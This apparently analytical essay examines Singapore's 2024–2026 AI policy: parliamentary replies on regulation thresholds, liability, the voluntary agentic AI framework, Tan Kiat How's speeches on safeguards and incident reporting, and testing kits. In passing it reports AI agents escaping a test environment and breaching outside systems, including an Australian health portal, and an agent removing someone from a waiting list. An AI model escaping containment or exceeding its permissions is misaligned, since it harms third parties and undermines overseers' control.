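Tan announced none of the rules above in his 2026 budget speech. MDDI's *COS 2026* (2026) shows that the ministry divided that debate by subject, with Teo speaking on AI, Tan on cybersecurity, and Rahayu Mahzam, then a Minister of State, on online safety. Rahayu brought up Grok. Petir.sg, the ruling party's publication, reports in *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026) that she said the ministry would "not hesitate" to act against social media services that broke its online safety code, which allows fines of up to S$1 million. She added that the ministry was studying whether AI chatbots needed safeguards.

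Tan's remarks on online harm in general go back to January 2024. Petir.sg's *Scams, deepfakes, fake news and other online harms are rising globally* (2024) quotes him as saying that people trust that norms govern behaviour on the street, and that "we must aspire to bring this to an online space as well".

In his speech of 2 March 2026 on protecting computer systems, Tan favoured compulsory rules. Owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems that services such as power, water and banking depend on, already have legal duties, including submitting audit reports to the Cyber Security Agency (CSA). Tan said the CSA was considering extending its standards to connected systems, because attackers use them as a way in. It also planned to inspect owners' defences on site. One security chief had told him that facing state-backed hackers was like bringing a knife to a gunfight.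 The government would share classified intelligence and its own detection tools with owners.

Tan also announced plans to raise the minimum security standard for home routers, and said CSA would explore a similar requirement for internet-connected cameras. Attackers had infected more than 2,700 devices in Singapore the year before. He spoke briefly about AI, agreeing with the MP Sharael Taha that autonomous AI agents were an emerging threat and saying CSA would test AI as a defence. He did not discuss deepfakes, watermarks or hiring.

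In May, MPs asked about models with advanced hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Tan told Parliament that CSA had directed infrastructure owners to review their defences urgently. Boards and chief executives had to lead the review rather than leave it to their IT teams, according to The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026).

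The router plan suggests what Tan meant at Tech Week in 2025, when he said Singapore would legislate once the risks were clear. Attackers were already exploiting a known weakness, a graded security standard existed, and the government could require every router on sale to meet it. He still said that "regulations and compliance can only go so far" and that he did not want to impose unnecessary costs. Few uses of generative AI meet the conditions for legislation as clearly as routers did, because there is no agreed standard for chatbots.

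### The July 2026 factors

The government said in an update to its national AI strategy that it would "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". The MP Alex Yeo asked what risk factors or thresholds would lead it to regulate a high-risk use of AI. He also asked whether it would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, such as decisions about jobs.

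MDDI (2026) replied on 7 July, without naming a speaker, that the need for regulation depends on three factors:

- how people deploy the technology
- the nature of the harm it may cause
- whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively

The government said that where existing measures fell short and it could design a suitable response, it would introduce one in good time, and it gave the election law as an example. It added that sector guidelines may not require compliance at first but help regulators gather feedback for later policy. It did not give a yes-or-no answer on human oversight.

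Suppose a retailer gets 2,000 applications for 20 jobs, and its AI tool rejects 1,800 before anyone reads them. The tool learned from the retailer's past hires to mark down applicants with gaps in employment, so it rejects many women who stopped work to raise children.

The retailer's deployment is a concern because no person checks the rejections. A tool that only sorted applications for a recruiter to read would be less worrying. But MDDI did not say that full automation alone calls for a rule, or how much human checking would make one unnecessary.

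One tool can deny hundreds of people a fair chance at a job in an afternoon. This harm is less serious than a wrong medical diagnosis and more serious than a bad film recommendation. The ministry's answer contains no scale for ranking it.

Existing measures are the hardest of the three to judge. The fair-employment guidelines apply now and the Act will apply from the end of 2027, so the government can say the law already covers the retailer. But an applicant won't learn from a rejection email that her employment gap counted against her, so she may never complain. The retailer might also argue that its tool used work history and not sex or caregiving. The government could reasonably want to see how the Act works before adding to it, which would delay any answer until 2028 or later.

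The factors are sensible to consider, but they don't set a threshold. Two officials could apply them to this retailer and reach opposite conclusions, and the retailer cannot use them to find out whether it has to change anything. A rule that a person must review every automated rejection would set a threshold, but a clerk could approve 1,800 rejections without reading them. That is a fair reason for the ministry to be wary of a simple cutoff, but it doesn't explain why the ministry could not say what evidence would persuade it that the existing measures had failed.

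### Liability, chatbots and harms without an owner

Two other replies in 2026 dealt with harms not specific to one sector. In May, Cai Yinzhou asked whether the government was considering strict liability for serious harm caused by a language model whose maker had taken reasonable precautions. Under strict liability, a company pays for the damage whether or not it was careless. Language models produce their answers partly by chance, so some risk remains after careful testing.

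MDDI (2026) agreed that some risk may remain. It pointed to the 2024 framework, to the laws on online crime and misinformation, and to tort and contract law, which the courts can apply to AI. But a negligence claim requires proof that somebody failed to take reasonable care, and Cai had asked about cases where everybody had taken such care. Contract law helps only if the injured person has a contract that covers the loss. The ministry said it shared his concerns and would consult lawyers, academics and industry about possible gaps in accountability.

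The second reply came after IMDA released voluntary transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots, asking organisations to explain a chatbot's capabilities, limits and safeguards. The MP Cassandra Lee asked whether the government would make basic disclosures compulsory in sensitive areas such as health care, children and personal data. MDDI (2026) answered on 8 September with the three factors from July but did not apply them to any of her examples.

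The main objection to regulating harm by harm, as these exchanges suggest, is that harms that cross sectors or have no clear regulator may go unaddressed until someone has been hurt. For example, a chatbot might encourage a lonely teenager to stop eating. The chatbot isn't a medical device, a bank or an employer, and the Online Safety Commission can't simply have a private conversation taken down as it could a post. Several agencies could take an interest, and each could reasonably think another was responsible.

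The government answers that its general laws apply whatever the technology, that it keeps looking for gaps, and that it will legislate when it finds one it can fix. The election law supports this, because Parliament passed it before any general election in which it was needed. The commission also has what the Ministry of Law calls a "no-wrong-door" policy, so a victim who goes to the wrong agency will be directed to the right one. That helps people already harmed, if some agency has the power to act.

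Elections have a date and a Returning Officer, so it was clear when the rule had to be ready and who would enforce it, but chatbot rules had no comparable deadline or obvious enforcer. Rahayu said in March that the ministry was studying safeguards for chatbots, and six months later the transparency guidelines were still voluntary.

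## AI agents and Tan's call for common safeguards, 2025 to 2026

AI agents can use other software, change records and spend money with little human direction. If an agent gets a returns policy wrong, it can mislead the customer, as a chatbot would, and also pay out the refund. In October 2025 the MP Andre Low asked what specific plan the government had for regulating AI agents, and whether it would seek legal powers over both their actions and the content they generate.

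MDDI (2025) replied on 14 October that many of the risks were "extensions of existing challenges". The reply did not name a speaker. It said that laws on data protection, fair employment and broadcasting already covered many AI risks, and that existing guidelines on risk management and human accountability also applied to agents. The ministry was reviewing how to strengthen these laws and guidelines for more autonomous systems, and GovTech, the government's technology agency, was experimenting with agents in public-sector work. The ministry did not directly answer Low's question about new legal powers.

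Extending existing safeguards to AI agents has considerable merit. A company that lets a new employee make payments will cap the amounts and check the employee's work, and it can do the same with an agent. But an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone checks, and nobody can discipline it afterwards, so a person or company has to be accountable for what it does.

### The January 2026 framework for agents

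Guidance written for agents followed three months later. Teo launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. IMDA had written it for organisations that build their own agents or buy them from others. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives two main reasons for it. Agents with access to sensitive data or payments may take unauthorised or mistaken actions, and people tend to over-trust a system that has worked well in the past, which is known as automation bias. The framework is voluntary and has four parts:

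- Assess and limit the risks in advance, by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's autonomy, tools and data.
- Make people meaningfully accountable, by setting checkpoints where a person must approve what the agent does next.
- Use technical controls throughout the agent's life, such as baseline tests and a list of approved services that it may connect to.
- Help users act responsibly, by telling them about the agent and training them.

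The furniture shop could apply all four if it replaced its chatbot with an agent that pays refunds. It might give the agent access to orders but not staff records, and have an employee approve any refund above S$100. It would test the agent on old complaints, block it from every payment service except the shop's own, and tell customers they were dealing with an agent.

The approvals are the weak point because an employee who has approved 300 correct refunds may stop checking them, like the clerk who approves job rejections unread. The shop therefore has to limit how many approval requests it sends to each person.

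### What would make it binding

Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, asked how the ministry would ensure human accountability for agents that deal with the public when no rule required companies to disclose them. She also asked what would trigger a move from voluntary guidance to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied on 6 May that, under the framework, organisations should not let agents take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and should tell users upfront that they are dealing with an agent. It did not say what would trigger enforceable standards. It wrote that uses of agents and the right safeguards were "still evolving", and that it would keep watching how each sector used agents and adjust the framework as necessary.

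That is a fair reason not to write detailed technical controls into law, but a weaker one for leaving disclosure voluntary, since companies can already tell customers when they are talking to an agent.

In August Cai Yinzhou asked what standard of care applied to companies that deploy agents, and whether requirements would become mandatory where the consequences were serious. MDDI (2026) answered on 5 August that controls should match a system's risks and autonomy. On mandatory requirements, it referred him to its July reply to Alex Yeo, which listed three factors for deciding when to regulate but set no threshold. A hospital could not tell from these answers how much human review of its agent a court or regulator would accept as sufficient.

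### Tan before and after the first breaches

Tan had spoken about autonomous attacks on 5 May, in the same parliamentary answer that discussed Anthropic's Mythos. He treated AI as amplifying an existing risk to the financial system (MDDI, 2026), which is close to the ministry's argument about extensions. He said nobody had yet seen fully autonomous agents run an attack from beginning to end, but that this was "a matter of time". He also said the government had no access to Mythos and could not test it, so it had to judge the risk from published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with AI companies.

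In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and breached another company's systems. MP Lee Hui Ying then asked how the government was assessing such risks. MDDI (2026) told her on 5 August that Tan had already addressed the question in May. His advice to patch software faster and monitor systems continuously was still sound, but he had given it when autonomous attacks were still only predicted.

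Tan's next major speech on AI, *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at AIMX Singapore* (Tan, 2026), delivered on 26 August, was about making good use of the technology. He noted that AI could now act through agents and pursue objectives "with less human direction", and concluded that companies should start with a problem worth solving. A nurse who knows where a clinic's routine breaks down could now build a tool to fix it. He listed "practical approaches to AI governance" among Singapore's strengths, but did not discuss the risks of agents or mention the July disclosures.

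### The FutureChina speech

Tan was much more specific about safeguards on 24 September, when he opened the FutureChina Global Forum, run by a non-profit that promotes ties between Singapore and China. By then Australia had revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal in June. Singapore had also joined about 20 countries and the European Commission in calling for control of frontier AI, the most capable models.

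Tan argued that countries could agree on "a few practical things" to ensure that "competition does not become recklessness", even if they did not all regulate AI in the same way (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

Tan began with evaluation, saying that countries need credible ways to measure what models can do, and more consistency in what they measure. This matters most for models that could help with advanced cyber operations or biological research, or that act on their own.

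He then said countries should agree on when extra safeguards start to apply, especially once an evaluation shows that a system has crossed an important capability threshold. Where a serious risk is foreseeable, developers should increasingly build the safeguards into the design. His examples were:

- controlling access to dangerous capabilities
- limiting the tools and systems that a model can reach
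- monitoring and logging what it does
- testing attempts to bypass its safeguards
- making sure that operators can intervene

Finally, he wanted agreements on reporting incidents and sharing information, so that countries could learn from serious failures and unexpected behaviour. The 2024 framework already included incident reporting as one of its nine dimensions, but mainly for companies. Tan was now proposing it between governments, with channels that stay open "even when competition is intense".

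These proposals depend on one another. Two countries could agree that a model able to break into a well-defended company network needs extra safeguards. But if one country's test gives the model a single attempt and the other's gives it fifty, the model may cross the threshold in only one of them. Reports of real incidents would help show whether the countries had set the threshold correctly. Tan did not suggest a threshold, and he did not say who would set one or whether developers would be legally required to act when a model crossed it.

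Other parts of the government went further. AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026) reports that the joint declaration of 22 September urged United Nations members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Four days later, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly that countries should explore all options, including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) also quotes him as saying, "Rules do not stop us or slow us down."

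Singapore's support for international control is consistent with its preference for voluntary guidance at home. That guidance is mostly for companies that deploy AI in Singapore, while the frontier developers are mostly American and Chinese, so a Singaporean law could reach them only in part. Tan's remarks about Mythos show that the government may not even be able to test their models. Common evaluations would give it information that it cannot get alone.

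### An agent that buys on someone's behalf

Tan also gave the forum the everyday example of an agent making a purchase for someone. People will ask who authorised the purchase, whether they can trace what the agent did, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. He said these questions were no longer abstract and were becoming "requirements for commerce".

A man might tell his agent to replace his washing machine for under S$800. The agent orders one for S$780 and adds a three-year service contract for S$240. He refuses to pay for the contract, and the shop insists that he ordered it.

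The customer authorised the agent to buy a machine within a limit he set, but the shop never saw his instructions, so it cannot tell whether the agent exceeded them. Each side can blame the other unless there is a record of the instructions, the offer and the order. Such a record would show whether the shop had presented the contract as compulsory or the agent had misread an optional extra.

Even a perfect record doesn't establish who should pay. If the agent misread the offer, the loss could fall on the man who chose to use it, the company that made it, or the shop that could have asked him to confirm. Tan asked who would be responsible but didn't answer. If the company offering the agent had followed the January framework, which is voluntary, it would probably have made him approve any extra charge, and that would have prevented the dispute.

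Payments firms have started on the problems that technology can solve. Lee reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa are working with MAS on common ways to identify and trust AI agents across their networks.

### The parliamentary exchange of 7 October 2026

The Australian breach prompted at least three MPs to file questions. Teo answered in writing on 6 October that no Singapore government agency had received a report of a cyberattack involving an unsupervised agent. This is only limited reassurance, because a Singapore agency could have been breached without knowing it. OpenAI discovered the Australian breach in August, two months after it happened, and took weeks more to alert the authorities, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026).

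Teo added that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. In July she had said the risks of agents were "honestly not completely well understood", as Young (2026) reported in *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*. In September she suggested that AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, according to Lee (2026) in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*.

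Tan answered follow-up questions in Parliament the next day. He said agents were creating new dimensions of risk, but that existing guidelines and regulations, including rules on reporting incidents, applied to them. The government was reviewing its frameworks and running trials to learn how to use agents responsibly. He urged private companies to "take appropriate care and responsibility". He said regulators were already working with operators of critical information infrastructure on which safeguards they needed, "whether voluntary or not", as Elysia Tan (2026) paraphrased him in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review*.

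Alex Yam asked whether AI developers had to notify the local authorities promptly of any incident. Tan replied that Singapore "certainly welcomes" frontier companies taking responsibility and fixing problems as soon as possible. But he said malicious actors could also adapt public models, so Singapore "cannot just wait for other people to tell us" about an attack. He said that Singapore's organisations had to protect themselves, especially those running critical infrastructure, and that the government would keep reviewing whether to update its incident-reporting rules.

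Tan was right that criminals won't report their own attacks, and that a country which relied on notices from developers would be badly defended. But Yam had asked about developers who know that their own system has caused an incident. In the Australian case, a duty to report promptly would have given the authorities several more weeks to respond, whatever the state of their defences. Tan's argument for self-defence is compatible with such a duty, and two weeks earlier he had called for countries to agree on incident reporting. AsiaOne's account of the exchange doesn't include a clear yes or no to Yam's question.

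On 28 October, at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot in which interested countries would agree on categories of AI incident and exchange information securely. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that the pilot would include near misses, which may not trigger existing reporting rules but still hold lessons. The pilot would let countries try Tan's September proposal. But governments can share only what they know, and Wong acknowledged that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers. Unless those companies are required to report incidents, the pilot could miss the most useful reports.

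### The script that exposed 95,000 email addresses

Tan also told Parliament about an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, who had used an AI tool to write a script for sending marketing emails. The script exposed the email addresses of more than 95,000 customers. Tan called it "commendable" for employees to try such tools on their own initiative, but said organisations needed to know how staff were using them and set suitable policies.

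Chee (2026), in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed*, reports that the employee asked the tool for a program to send a mass email in batches but did not tell it to hide the recipients from one another, so each email showed up to 1,000 addresses. The faulty code differed from correct code by a couple of brackets. The employee had tested the program by reading its activity logs and never looked at a test email. No supervisor checked the work, and the company had no policy on using generative AI.

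The PDPC, the data protection regulator, attributed the incident to human error, not a malfunction in the tool. It accepted a voluntary undertaking in which the company promised independent technical review of AI-generated code that involves personal data. The law allows fines of up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of a company's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

This case supports the view that AI risks extend older ones. A person could have written the same faulty script, checking a test email would have caught the error, and an existing law covered the result. The case provides little evidence about agents, however, because the AI tool only wrote the script and an employee ran it.

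It also gives a real example of a company that voluntary guidance had not reached. Bee Cheng Hiang had no rules for the first AI tool it used in its business, though Singapore had published AI guidance since 2019. One company doesn't show how common this is.

### A steady position or a slow review

Tan's answer on 7 October closely followed the ministry's reply to Low a year earlier. Both described the risks of agents as "extensions of existing challenges" and said the government was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen these frameworks and systems" for agents' increased autonomy while watching developments abroad. As Elysia Tan quotes him, he added only the word "also" to the ministry's sentence about this review. The passages on trials are also nearly the same.

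The unchanged sentence may reflect a settled government position, as ministers often answer from agreed wording. Officials still acted on agents. IMDA published the framework for agents between the two answers, and a week after the second, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced a kit for testing agents. It extends the Starter Kit for chatbots and similar applications, which IMDA released in final form in January 2026.

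The new kit covers whether an agent reached the right outcome and how it got there, including the tools it used, the data it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that an agent booking a gym class in Australia removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the class was booked could have passed the agent. More than 20 companies that deploy or test AI helped with the kit. Ng also named the first five testing firms to win accreditation. Participants in the 2025 pilot had asked for accredited testers, so the government acted on their feedback in this case.

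The review can also be read as slow. Autonomous attacks were only a prediction at the start of that year, and by its end a foreign government had suffered one, yet Tan gave Parliament no findings from the review and no date for finishing it. The framework and the testing kit are voluntary. Low, Lim and Cai had each asked about binding rules, but none learned what evidence would lead the government to introduce any.

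Both readings are partly right. The charge of slowness is unfair to the government's guidance and tests, which it has produced steadily, but it had moved very little on binding duties by October 2026. Teo's statement about stronger safeguards may mean that this is changing, but she announced only a study.

Jasmin Lau, who is also a Senior Minister of State in the ministry, gave the next substantial answer on 4 November. The MP Tin Pei Ling had proposed a national registry where a shop or bank could verify an agent's identity and what its owner allows it to do. Lau said trust depends on knowing an agent's identity, what it may do and who is accountable for it. Tan had raised similar questions about purchases.

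According to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026), MAS is working with financial institutions and AI firms on a system that would check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction and keep a record for auditors. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system, which matches web addresses to computers, could also identify agents. GovTech is building an internal registry of government agents and the officers responsible for them. Lau supported Tin's aims but said the government would build on industry standards before assessing whether a national registry was needed.

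For the man with the unwanted service contract, the MAS system could block a payment above his limit or show later what he had authorised. Lau said someone must always be accountable for an agent. If the agent had stayed within its authority but misread the offer, the man and the shop would have to rely on contract law to determine who was accountable.
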